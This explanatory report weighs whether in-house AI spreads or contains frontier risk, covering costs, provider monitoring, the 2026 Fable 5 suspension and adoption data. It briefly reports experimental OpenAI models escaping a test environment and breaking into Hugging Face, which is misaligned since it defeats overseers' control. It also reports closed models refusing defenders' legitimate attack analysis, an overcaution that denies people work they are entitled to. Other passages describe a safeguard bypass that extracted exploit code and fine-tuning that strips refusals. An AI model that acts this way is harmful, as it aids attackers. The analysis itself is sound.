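# Does widespread in-house AI training spread frontier risk or contain it?

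## What does bringing AI in-house mean, and how could it change frontier risk?

General-purpose AI models can draft text, read documents, write software and do many other tasks without being designed separately for each one. Most organisations that use them rent them. A company such as OpenAI or Anthropic keeps the model on its own servers or a cloud partner's, and customers send it requests through an application programming interface (API), a set of rules by which one program calls another. Such a company is called an API provider. Bringing AI in-house means running a model on hardware or cloud accounts that the organisation controls, adapting a model to the organisation's own data, or building one from scratch. PNC, a large bank based in Pittsburgh, is doing some of this. *Why PNC is building its own 'AI factory'* (Place, 2026) reports that the bank wants to depend less on technology companies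 and protect itself from rising costs.

For most firms, bringing AI in-house is a purchasing decision, but it also matters for public safety because the most capable models could help someone do severe harm. A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability available at the time. Frontier risk is the chance of severe, large-scale harm from such models, through misuse, accident or a model acting against its operators' intent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, describes a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. It also reports that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons.

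API providers look for misuse and can cut a customer off, but no provider monitors an organisation that runs its own model. However, that organisation may be a regulated business using the model for one routine purpose, and a single supplier's failure no longer affects it along with thousands of other customers.

### Weights, training and use

A model consists mostly of numbers called weights. A neural network passes data through layers of simple processing units, and each weight sets the strength of a connection between two units. Training adjusts the weights to improve the outputs. Anyone who has the file of trained weights can run the model and change it. These files are large but ordinary. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a family of six models, the largest model has 375 billion parameters (here, weights) and takes up 758 gigabytes, while the smallest has 0.9 billion and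 takes up 2.2 gigabytes.

Training has two main stages. In pretraining, developers run billions or trillions of examples through the model to give it broad knowledge. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they adapt the model to particular tasks and shape its behaviour, including teaching it to refuse dangerous requests. They may fine-tune it on chosen examples or use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Inference means using the finished model to answer a request.

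The two stages can differ greatly in cost. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) puts the computing cost of the reinforcement-learning stage of R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, at about $294,000. Estimates for complete training runs of that generation ranged from $79 million for GPT-4 to $192 million for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. An organisation that starts from somebody else's pretrained model avoids most of the cost of a complete run.

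Open-weight models make that possible, since anyone can download their weights. Most come without the training data or code, so "open source" is usually the wrong name for them. Publishing the weights is permanent, because a hosting site can take down its own files but can't remove the copies people have already made.

### Five steps from renting to building

Suppose a bank uses a closed model through an API to read loan applications and contracts, extract the figures and flag odd clauses. It could bring this work in-house in stages, and the table shows what changes at each one. The table measures computation in FLOP (single arithmetic operations) and covers only the training the organisation does itself.

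| Step | Who holds the weights | Who sees the traffic | Who can withdraw the model | Training computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renting a closed model in one's own cloud account | The cloud host | The customer, and for some models the host | The developer or the host | None |
| Self-hosting an open-weight model | The organisation, and anyone else who downloads it | The organisation | Nobody, once it has a copy | None |
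| Fine-tuning that model | The organisation holds its own variant | The organisation | Nobody | About 2 × 10^19 FLOP in the bank's case |
| Continuing its pretraining | The organisation holds its own variant | The organisation | Nobody | About 2 × 10^23 FLOP per trillion tokens for a large model |
| Training from scratch | The organisation alone, unless it publishes | The organisation | Only the organisation | From below 10^22 FLOP for a small model to about 5 × 10^26 for the largest known |

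Renting a model through a cloud account changes less than the term "in-house" suggests. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells access to other companies' models through a service called Bedrock. It runs them in deployment accounts that the developers cannot enter, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*, and the customer never receives the weights. Most models on Bedrock allow zero data retention, which means nobody keeps the customer's prompts or outputs after the model answers. AWS's *Data retention* lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 as exceptions. AWS normally keeps prompts and outputs from these models for up to 30 days and may have staff review them, but it does not pass them to Anthropic.

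The customer cannot stop a model from being withdrawn. InfoQ (2026) reported that on 12 June 2026, three days after Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 became available on Bedrock, Anthropic asked AWS to revoke access to both for all users, citing a US export control directive. AWS now gives instructions for enabling Fable 5, so that model's withdrawal was temporary. A bank with loan files waiting to be processed would still have needed another model that day.

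Self-hosting removes that possibility, because the developer can't see how the bank uses the model or take it back. If the bank rents the machines, the provider could close the account, but the bank could move its copy elsewhere. The hardware it needs depends on the model. PYMNTS's *Small AI Models Give Banks a Way to Keep Sensitive Data In-House* (2026) describes new models that run on a laptop or a single chip, which may be enough for document analysis. Larger models need more. NVIDIA publishes instructions for running GLM-5.2, a large Chinese open-weight model, on one server with eight of its H200 chips. Akash Network, a marketplace for rented computing, estimates that Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes up 1.56 terabytes, needs about 16 such chips in practice.

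Someone willing to wait longer for output can do without some of that hardware. *The Ingestion Tax* (2026) ran Kimi K3 on one Apple machine with 128 gigabytes of memory by reading weights from storage as needed. Its best version took 1.87 seconds per token (a word or piece of a word). At that speed, a thousand-token answer would take about half an hour, and an agent producing a million tokens would need about three weeks. A determined individual can therefore run a very large model, but too slowly for long autonomous work.

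Fine-tuning adds remarkably little computation. Say the bank takes a model of 32 billion parameters and trains it on 100 million tokens of its own annotated documents. A standard approximation allows six operations per parameter per token:

6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × 10^8 ≈ 2 × 10^19 FLOP

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, converts such totals into chip time by dividing them by the speed a chip achieves in training, which is a share of its peak speed. It uses a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second. If the bank achieves 30% of that, the job takes about 18 hours on one chip, which costs $54 at $3 an hour. Failed attempts and salaries would add far more.

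Continued pretraining suits an organisation that wants to deepen a model's knowledge of a whole field. Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, did this. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the team started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model with 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active at a time. They pretrained it further, mostly on code, then applied reinforcement learning on realistic programming tasks. Cursor rated the result comparable to the best systems of the time on public coding tests. Each trillion tokens of further pretraining on a model like this takes about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, ten thousand times as much compute as the bank's fine-tune.

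A company that trains from scratch doesn't build on another developer's model. A bank could not do this at the frontier. The largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate, some 26 million times the bank's fine-tune, and the computation behind frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. But training a small model, with one billion parameters and a trillion tokens, takes 6 × 10^21 FLOP, well under what a project like Cursor's needs. The steps therefore measure independence from suppliers, which is a poor guide to danger. A hobbyist who downloads a powerful model and trains nothing could pose more danger than a bank that trains a weak one from scratch.

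### What would count as spread, and what as containment

Frontier risk spreads when more actors hold dangerous capability that nobody else can see or stop. The test is to choose one ability, such as writing working attacks on widely used software, and count the actors who can use a model with that ability without any outside party being able to observe or stop them. Subtracting those who could have done so even if organisations had stayed with their providers gives the number added by moving in-house. This comparison matters because much of the capability is already public. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the same idea as marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other technologies pose.

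Containment means that accountable owners hold AI capability in narrower systems with fewer shared points of failure. Each part needs its own evidence. An accountable owner is an identifiable organisation that answers for what the system does and knows enough about it to do so. Banks often lack that knowledge. McKenzie (2026), in *Banks are outsourcing their AI strategies to their vendors*, argues that they are becoming accountable for vendors' systems that they did not design and cannot see into. Self-hosting closes part of that gap because the bank can test its model at will and keep every log, though it may still know little about the model's pretraining data.

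Fine-tuning a general model on loan files makes it better at handling them but does not reliably remove what it learned about chemistry or hacking. The restriction to a narrow task comes mostly from the software around the model, which might accept only documents from one internal queue, return only a form with fixed fields, and have no connection to the internet. An auditor could check these restrictions. If the bank gives every employee an open chat window to the same model, this part of the containment claim fails.

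We can assess shared points of failure by comparing how many organisations a single fault, theft or shutdown would hit before and after AI moves in-house. The move can spread risk and contain it at the same time, in different organisations or even within one.

### Access, visibility and dependence

People discussing in-house AI often conflate three effects: new access to dangerous capability, lost visibility of its use, and reduced dependence on a few companies. The bank's move to a fine-tuned open-weight model shows that these effects can occur separately.

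The bank changes almost nothing about who has access to the model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) traces permanent, widely distributed access to the release of weights, so the model was already available to everyone before the bank downloaded it. Its capability can be considerable, since open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months on average in May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

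Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the training data are harmless (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*), so the bank may end up with a model that has weaker safeguards than the one it downloaded and not notice. But anyone who wants a model without safeguards can get one more easily than by stealing the bank's. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) counts thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

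Moving AI in-house could even slightly reduce access to frontier models. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* mentions misuse by people who had stolen business customers' credentials. Unless a bank keeps its API account for other work, moving in-house leaves one fewer set of credentials to steal.

Bringing AI in-house does make its use less visible to outsiders. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) explains that a company hosting a model can monitor use, limit its rate, investigate abuse, update safeguards and revoke access, but can do none of this with a downloaded copy. Anthropic argues that this loss matters most for sophisticated misuse, which attackers can split across many sessions and accounts so that no single exchange looks alarming. Nobody outside the bank would now notice if an intruder or a rogue employee misused its model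 this way.

How much the public loses depends on what the provider saw before. If the bank had zero data retention, there was no stored record to search, though automatic checks could still run on each request as it passed. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes an intermediate arrangement for most OpenAI models, in which AWS keeps only the traffic its automatic classifiers flag. The traffic here is loan applications, so the loss is small, and the bank's own security team, which now has the full record, may make up for some of it.

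Bringing AI in-house also makes the bank less dependent on outside providers, as it wanted, so a withdrawal like the one in June would no longer stop its work. Tse and colleagues count reduced reliance on any single point of failure among the benefits of open weights. But they also warn that when many applications rest on a few base models, a flaw in one model reaches every application built on it, and no central host can repair it for everyone. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, outside evaluators found the new version excessively flattering and liable to encourage self-harm, and OpenAI restored the old version for its users. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month.

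So the bank exchanges the risk of a supplier's sudden decision for the risk of an inherited flaw that it must find and fix itself. It also still depends on the developer of its base model, which may stop publishing new models or tighten the licence. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) warns of a "dead end" for organisations that rely on successive releases from others. The bank's existing copy would keep working but fall behind better models elsewhere. The exchange may well be worthwhile for the bank, but it has little effect on frontier risk unless many important institutions choose the same base model and fail together.

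The balance changes if a criminal group takes the bank's place. The weights it downloads were also public already, so the download creates no new access in the strict sense. But the provider's monitoring was aimed at customers like this one, so the loss of visibility is large. Reduced dependence is now a harm rather than a benefit, because the provider can no longer restrain the group by closing its account. A technology company that trains a new frontier model for its own use is a different case, because it becomes a new holder of dangerous capability, however accountable it may be.

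Ordinary adopters may still affect access indirectly. If demand from banks and other businesses leads developers to publish weights they would otherwise have kept closed, the bank has contributed a little to a release that the criminal group can also download.

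## Why are organisations turning away from AI providers, and how many have left?

The size of that contribution depends on how many organisations leave their providers and where they go. Their reasons for leaving help to predict where. A company that wants no outsider to see its data will probably run a model on machines it controls, while one that wants to spend less can rent a cheaper model from another host, though that host can still see its traffic and close its account. Executives mostly mention four worries: that a provider will learn from their data or compete with them, that it will cut them off, that a government will force it to cut them off, and that frontier models cost too much.

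### Learning from customers and competing with them

In July 2026 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, warned companies that they pay for AI twice, once in money and again in the proprietary knowledge they must reveal before a model becomes useful to them. Alex Karp, chief executive of the data-analysis company Palantir, gave a similar warning the same month. Forlini (2026), in *As OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy*, reports both warnings and the response from OpenAI and Anthropic, which have stated that they do not train their models on business customers' data.

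That answer deals with only part of the worry. A provider that never trained on a customer's documents could still notice which tasks its customers automate and plan its own products accordingly. Many data security experts suspect something like this, according to Forlini, but they are describing what providers could do and do not show that any provider has done it. Nadella and Karp also have products to sell. Microsoft owns GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant that competes with Anthropic's Claude Code. Palantir competes with OpenAI and Anthropic to be the platform through which businesses and governments use AI, according to Axios' *The revolt against U.S. AI labs*.

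The evidence that providers compete with their customers is firmer. In February 2025 Anthropic launched Claude Code, a direct competitor to Cursor, which was then one of its best customers. A year later Anthropic released tools for legal and financial work, and shares fell in RELX and Thomson Reuters, which sell software to those professions. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) discusses these launches alongside the providers' contracts. Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers to use its services to build a competing product, while Google's and OpenAI's forbid using theirs to develop competing models.

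Anthropic has enforced its terms. It cut off the coding start-up Windsurf in April 2025, when OpenAI was about to buy it, then OpenAI itself that August, and xAI in January 2026. Each customer was a rival AI developer or was about to join one. A bank that uses AI to read loan applications is unlikely to be cut off in this way, but a software company that sells an AI assistant to lawyers has more reason to worry.

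Some companies now call their goal "sovereign AI". Governments used the term first, to mean national control over AI models, data and computing. In business it can mean anything from owning the chips to running a downloaded model in a rented cloud account, so a company that announces a sovereign AI strategy may have changed very little. Rob Gregory, chief information security officer at the advisory firm Optiv, told Forlini that companies are "trading control for responsibility". They need more technical staff, and they may have to give up the best available performance in areas such as coding and financial analysis.

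### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic's withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026 affected all users of the two models, not only AWS's customers. Both products use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work. At 5:21 pm Eastern time that day, Anthropic received a government directive barring all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The letter gave no details of the national security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models remained available.

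Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had prompted Fable 5 in a way that got past its safeguards and led it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on weaker models. Many, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could produce the exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, everything the order kept from attackers was available to them elsewhere.

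Customers in the security industry made a similar complaint. On 14 June more than a hundred technology and security executives, from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google, asked the government to lift the ban. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that their letter said the ban had taken the best models away from defenders. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, told the outlet that blunt restrictions could "push workarounds into less transparent channels". A safety measure aimed at one provider could in this way reduce oversight overall, though Gloster offered this as a warning and did not say it had already happened.

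The government let Mythos 5 return to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies on 26 June, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day, nineteen days after the order. In return, the government got expanded early access to test future models. Anthropic also trained a new classifier, an automatic filter that checks requests and answers. It blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but it also stops harmless programming requests more often.

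Such refusals can drive users to open-weight models. In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open models. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack, leading closed models refused to help because the work looked like hacking, so the staff used the open-weight GLM-5.2 instead. This account comes from the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026), whose author works for Reflection, which develops open-weight models.

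European politicians treated the June order as a question of national independence. Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, said British hospitals had been piloting the model and companies had been testing it. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that others can unplug infrastructure a country does not control. Rennolds's *'Wake-up call'* includes both statements. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) called the order a significant step towards making such cut-offs normal. A European Commission spokesperson said emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners".

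Researchers quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* disagreed about how Europe should respond. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin wanted Europe to develop and run its own capable models. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not build a model to match Fable 5 and should instead secure access through contracts, backed by data-centre investment and the threat of trade measures. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen wanted more than one European provider, since the companies that publish open-weight models today might stop doing so.

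Most of these proposals would replace an American provider with a European one or place tighter obligations on the American one. Neither change would require customers to run models themselves, and a European provider could monitor its customers as an American one does. In its own plan, published nine days before the order, the Commission aims to triple the EU's data-centre capacity in five to seven years. But only about 10% of cloud contracts would include a strong European sovereignty standard, according to *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026). The rest would stay open to all suppliers.

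The damage was limited, because few organisations can have depended on a three-day-old model and Anthropic's older ones were still available. The precedent is more worrying for customers, because the order took effect immediately and even American companies that it did not name lost access. A promise from Anthropic never to cut off a customer would not have helped those companies.

### OpenAI's notice to Cursor

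Cursor's case began when Elon Musk's SpaceX, which had absorbed his AI developer xAI in February 2026, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August. Cursor's programming tool offered models from several developers, and the company had become one of the largest buyers of other firms' models. After the purchase, Cursor belonged to a direct competitor of one of its main suppliers.

On 28 August OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to stop supplying models to Cursor, and proposed 12 November as the final day. Its stated reason, in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), was that it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms of service. It cited Twitter's breach of its contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and Musk's admission under oath in 2026 that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. The Cursor contract gave OpenAI a limited time to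 cancel after a change of control. OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract allowed, but said it would not supply new models in the meantime.

Commercial rivalry may have contributed too. OpenAI sells its own coding tool, Codex, and had just been in court with Musk, whose lawsuit against it failed in May. Michael Truell, a co-founder of Cursor, responded that Cursor had treated OpenAI's platform as neutral infrastructure for years, according to Crowdfund Insider's *OpenAI Terminates Cursor Collab Following SpaceX Acquisition*. Hours after the announcement, Anthropic said it would add computing power for Claude models in Cursor, according to a report carried by Euronext.

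OpenAI extended access on 12 November instead of shutting it off, and on 2 December the two companies announced a new agreement. The tool, which SpaceX had renamed Grok Build that week, now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including the Astra models that OpenAI had been preparing when it gave notice. The deal also strengthens protections around the use of OpenAI's models and their outputs, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build*. Reuters confirms the reversal in *OpenAI Reverses Plan To Cut SpaceX-Owned Grok Build Access To Its Models* (2026).

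Developers therefore kept the existing OpenAI models throughout, and even after a shutoff they could have connected the tool to their own OpenAI accounts at standard prices. Cursor still had to spend three months planning for a loss it could not prevent. It was well placed to do so because it had a wealthy owner, its own models and other suppliers eager to replace OpenAI. A small software company that depended on one provider would have found it much harder to cope that autumn.

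### Cost

Many companies complain that frontier models are expensive. Uber's chief technology officer said the company had already overrun its 2026 AI budget, according to The Decoder (2026). The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase kept its AI costs flat by using Chinese open-weight models, Axios reports, and Microsoft was considering DeepSeek. Karp's attack on the AI companies was also partly about price. He said they charged too much and that chief executives privately complained of getting "no value" from their tools.

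Spending records from Ramp, which sells corporate cards and expense software, give some idea of how sensitive businesses are to price. Fable 5 cost roughly $10 per million tokens, twice as much as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A month after its return, Fable 5 made up only 6% of the tokens businesses bought from Anthropic, while Sol made up 25% of those they bought from OpenAI. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* concludes that Fable 5 had reached the limit of what businesses would pay for better performance. Price may not be the whole explanation, because Anthropic also required 30-day retention of Fable 5 customers' data, which many companies disliked.

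Companies can also save money without changing provider. Some now make a cheaper model the default for all staff, and much of the growth in use has come from mid-range models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Anthropic's Sonnet series. Providers have also cut prices. The average price businesses paid per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March to $0.68 in September, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026). Each cut weakens the financial case for running a model in-house, which also requires hardware and specialist staff.

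### How many have left

There seems to be no reliable public count of the organisations that self-host, fine-tune or train their own models. The available figures measure related things, and most come from companies or investors with a stake in the answer.

Ramp's index records which AI suppliers a company pays. It covers about 70,000 companies, most of them American (Willison, 2026). To estimate the use of open-weight models, Ramp counts the customers of model-serving platforms, which offer hundreds of models through one account. Vercel sells a gateway that passes requests from software to AI models, and its *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) counts the tokens that pass through. The investor Tunguz uses similar data from OpenRouter, a service that lets developers switch between models. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* reports figures from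 Together AI and Fireworks, which host open-weight models for customers. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated the closed providers' share of the business market.

| Quantity | Figure | Who counted |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations self-hosting a model | No reliable public count | |
| Organisations fine-tuning a model | No reliable public count; over 95% of Fireworks' traffic comes from models specialised on customers' data | Fireworks, through Constellation Research |
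| Organisations training from scratch | No reliable public count | |
| Businesses paying for a model-serving platform, August 2026 | 6.4% of businesses that spend on AI; 3.6% of all businesses | Ramp |
| Open-weight share of tokens through Vercel's gateway, June 2026 | 29%, up from 11% in April | Vercel |
| Open-weight share of spending through the same gateway | Under 4% | Vercel |
| Open-weight share of tokens on OpenRouter, latest snapshot (undated) | 69.1%, among models classed as open or closed | Tunguz |
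| Share of US business API use held by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, end of 2025 | About 88% | Menlo Ventures, through the World Economic Forum |

Ramp's 6.4% could overstate or understate how many organisations self-host. The platforms also sell access to closed models, so some of their customers may never use an open-weight one. But a company that downloads a model and runs it on its own servers doesn't need a platform and may not be counted.

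The token counts look more dramatic, partly because open-weight models are so cheap. If they handled 29% of Vercel's tokens for at most 4% of the money, each token from a closed model cost about ten times as much on average:

(96 ÷ 71) / (4 ÷ 29) ≈ 9.8

A company could therefore send a large share of its routine work to an open-weight model while still spending nearly all its budget on closed ones. The difference between Vercel's 29% and OpenRouter's 69% also shows that the results depend heavily on whose customers are sampled. OpenRouter attracts developers who want to compare models and change them often, unlike a large insurer with a three-year contract. Tunguz notes that use jumps when new open models come out.

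An open-weight model rented from a host is not self-hosted, which matters for oversight because the host runs the model on its own machines, can usually see the traffic, and can refuse service. The customer gains some independence, because it can take the same public weights to another host if the first one closes its account, but it gains little privacy, because its data still goes to an outside company. Constellation Research expects renting to spread faster than self-hosting because it spares customers the infrastructure work.

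The same applies to fine-tuning. Fireworks processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, nearly all from specialised models, so plenty of customised AI is in use. But those models run on Fireworks' service, and a few very large customers could account for much of the traffic. Together AI claims to have grown from about 30 billion tokens a month to more than 400 trillion in nine months. This increase of about 13,000 times mainly reflects how small the starting figure was.

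Training a large general-purpose model from scratch is almost certainly the rarest choice. Brookings notes that even Apple, which could afford to try, chose Google's models instead. A company can train a small specialised model for far less, but nobody seems to have counted how many do.

### Distrust or price?

Businesses trying open-weight models are mostly heavier customers of OpenAI and Anthropic and still pay them, which suggests that distrust isn't driving the move. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) reports that 96.4% of businesses using model-serving platforms in June 2026 also paid OpenAI or Anthropic. Of these platform users, 93.2% paid Anthropic, compared with 42.4% of all businesses in Ramp's sample.

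The median platform user spent $248 per employee on AI that month, about 23 times as much as the median business that spent anything on AI, so these companies aren't simply cutting costs. Ramp suggests that cheap models let them do more with AI. A company might use Claude for difficult programming and DeepSeek to sort millions of support messages that would otherwise go unsorted. Fortune (2026) lists price, easier fine-tuning, control and assurance about data as reasons for choosing Chinese open-weight models, and a single company could easily have all four reasons.

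The June suspension apparently had little immediate effect on American buyers. If fear of a government cut-off were a strong motive, use of the platforms should have jumped afterwards, but it kept growing at about the same pace. It rose from 4.5% of AI-spending businesses in January to 5.8% in June, or about 0.26 percentage points a month, then to 6.4% in August, or 0.3 points a month. Anthropic's share of businesses also rose between June and August, from 42.4% to 43.8%. However, companies may need more than two months to move their systems, and the order targeted foreigners, who barely feature in Ramp's sample. European companies may have reacted more strongly.

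Providers' revenue also kept growing. OpenAI's annualised revenue had passed $40 billion by August, up 35% since the start of the quarter, according to a press report quoted by Willison. That total includes consumer subscriptions, so it is only indirect evidence about businesses. Vercel's figures are more direct evidence. Total spending through its gateway rose 27% in June, and at least 96% of that month's spending went to closed models. Customers therefore spent about 22% more on closed models in June than they had on all models in May (1.27 × 0.96 ≈ 1.22).

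Among the top 1% of companies by AI spending, median monthly AI spending per employee fell 9.7% in August, to $7,205. Ramp attributes the drop to holidays, price cuts and cheaper models from the same providers, and says open-weight models were not the cause.

Many companies have protected themselves by adding suppliers instead of leaving them. Ramp's lead economist, Kharazian (2026), reports that 16% of the businesses in its data paid both OpenAI and Anthropic in February 2026, twice the share a year earlier. The practice is much more common in large firms. Messer (2026), in *Rent the model. Own the harness. Own the network*, reports that 81% of enterprises run three or more families of models, up from 68%. Messer, an AI entrepreneur who warns about dependence on the big providers, still advises companies to rent the model and own the "harness", the software around it. Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026),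 who work for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, concluded from a survey of technology chiefs at 100 of the world's largest companies that a small group of suppliers still dominates (*Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*).

So price explains more of the visible movement than distrust does, and in most cases an outside company can still see the traffic. The companies that distrust providers most are the hardest to find in these figures. If one of them downloaded GLM-5.2, ran it on servers it already owned and cancelled its Claude subscription, Ramp would see only the cancellation, which would look much the same as a switch to Google.

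## When have other industries built for themselves, and when have they bought?

Earlier industries offer some guidance on whether the companies now running their own models will still be doing so in ten years, which spending figures can't show. Factories once had to choose between generating electricity and buying it, and large companies later faced the same choice over computing. Economists call this choice "make or buy" and have a theory of how firms decide.

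### Why firms make what they could buy

In textbook economics, prices direct workers and materials to their best uses, so a manufacturer could in principle buy every task separately from an independent worker. Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, argued that firms exist because using the market has costs. A buyer has to find out prices and negotiate a contract for each exchange. One long-term contract would save some of this trouble, but nobody can foresee exactly what they will want in five years, so the contract sets only the limits of what the supplier must do, and the buyer decides the details later. The buyer then directs the supplier's work much as an employer would, and Coase calls this arrangement a firm.

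Coase also noticed that governments can influence whether companies do work themselves or buy it from others. A sales tax applies when one company buys from another but not when a company does the same work itself, so it makes firms larger than they would otherwise be. Safeguards that apply only to rented models could similarly encourage companies to run their own. Anthropic's data-retention rule for Fable 5, for example, is a drawback of renting that a company can avoid by running its own model.

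Oliver Williamson won a Nobel prize for turning Coase's idea into predictions. His central concept is asset specificity, which is how much value an investment loses if its owner has to use it for another purpose or with another partner. A delivery van has low specificity because any business could use it, while a machine that stamps the doors of one car model has high specificity. What staff learn by working with one supplier can be specific too. Williamson (2009), in *Transaction Cost Economics*, predicts that firms will buy generic goods and tend to make things that require specific investments. Many suppliers may bid for the first contract, but once the buyer and the winner have adapted to each other, neither can easily leave, even at renewal.

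That dependence makes hold-up possible, in which one side uses the other's investment to force better terms. *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) gives the example of a printer who installs a press for a publisher and charges $5,500 a day, which just covers $4,000 in fixed costs and $1,500 in running costs. The next-best customer would pay $3,500. Once the press is in place, the publisher can cut its offer to just over that amount, and the printer will do best to accept, losing almost $2,000 a day.

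The printer can also demand better terms from the publisher by threatening to remove the press. Even if removing it would break the contract, a newspaper can't wait for a court to decide. Klein and colleagues suggest this is why newspaper publishers generally owned their presses while book publishers generally did not. A book can come out a few weeks late, and printers anywhere in the country can produce it.

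Their best-known case is General Motors, which agreed in 1919 to buy nearly all its closed car bodies from Fisher Body for ten years, at cost plus 17.6%. Demand for closed cars then soared. GM came to think the price was too high, and Fisher refused to build its plants next to GM's. GM already owned 60% of Fisher and bought the rest in 1926. Economists have since disputed whether Fisher exploited its position.

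Owning the supplier does not make everyone cooperate, however. *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) defines ownership as the right to make every decision a contract leaves open. If a publisher wants a second print run and the contract doesn't mention one, the owner of the press decides. Buying the press gives the publisher that right but takes it from the printer, who then has less reason to put effort into the business. Ownership should therefore go to whichever side's effort matters more and is harder to specify in a contract.

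Grossman and Hart test this on American insurance agents, some of whom own their client lists. Agents who owned their lists brought in about 65% of premiums for property and casualty insurance, but only about 12% for life insurance. Clients renew car or home insurance often, and good service from the agent helps keep them, whereas a life policy can run for decades whatever the agent does.

Whoever controls an AI model's weights makes the decisions that a contract leaves open. A bank that needs to make those decisions itself has a reason to run its own copy. If it depends more on the developer's continual improvements, it is better off renting access.

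### When the more expensive option is rational

Suppose a company pays $1 million a year to use a model through an API, and running a similar model itself would cost $1.2 million a year. The company has built its software, tests and staff training around the provider's model, so switching to another provider that charges the same price would cost $900,000. Over three years, renting would cost $3 million and running its own model would cost $3.6 million.

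After the first year, the provider can raise its prices by a total of almost $900,000 before the company would gain by leaving. Say there is a 40% chance that it does. Say there is also a 10% chance that the provider cuts the company off instead, costing it the $900,000 move and $2.1 million in lost business. The expected cost of renting is then:

$3.0m + (0.4 × $0.9m) + (0.1 × $3.0m) = $3.66m

The in-house option is now $60,000 cheaper, even though its running costs are 20% higher. But if the chance of a price rise is 20%, renting costs $3.48 million and is cheaper.

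The company could also keep a second provider connected and tested. If this costs $100,000 a year, cuts the cost of moving to $100,000 and limits the business lost in a cut-off to $200,000, the total falls further:

$3.3m + (0.4 × $0.1m) + (0.1 × $0.3m) = $3.37m

Adding a second supplier is the cheapest of the three arrangements, which may explain why so many businesses have done it instead of leaving the supplier they had. Klein and colleagues point out that fear of hold-up can lead buyers to pay for standby facilities they would not otherwise want. But a second supplier helps only if the same event doesn't stop both. A European company worried about another American export order would need a backup outside American control.

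### Factories and electric power

American factories began to use electric motors in the 1880s. Many generated their own current in what engineers called an isolated plant, while others bought it from a central station. The choice was still difficult in 1907, when the engineering writer H. S. Knowlton described how scores of small, badly run plants frustrated central-station managers. The managers saw this duplication as "an idle waste of capital", according to a passage Giberson quotes in *The central station and the isolated plant*. Knowlton added that distribution costs limited how cheaply a central station could sell electricity.

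Atack and Bateman, in *Power in manufacturing*, give the capacity of factory motors that ran on each source of power.

| Year | Motors on purchased power (million horsepower) | Motors on the factory's own power (million horsepower) | Purchased share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 37% |
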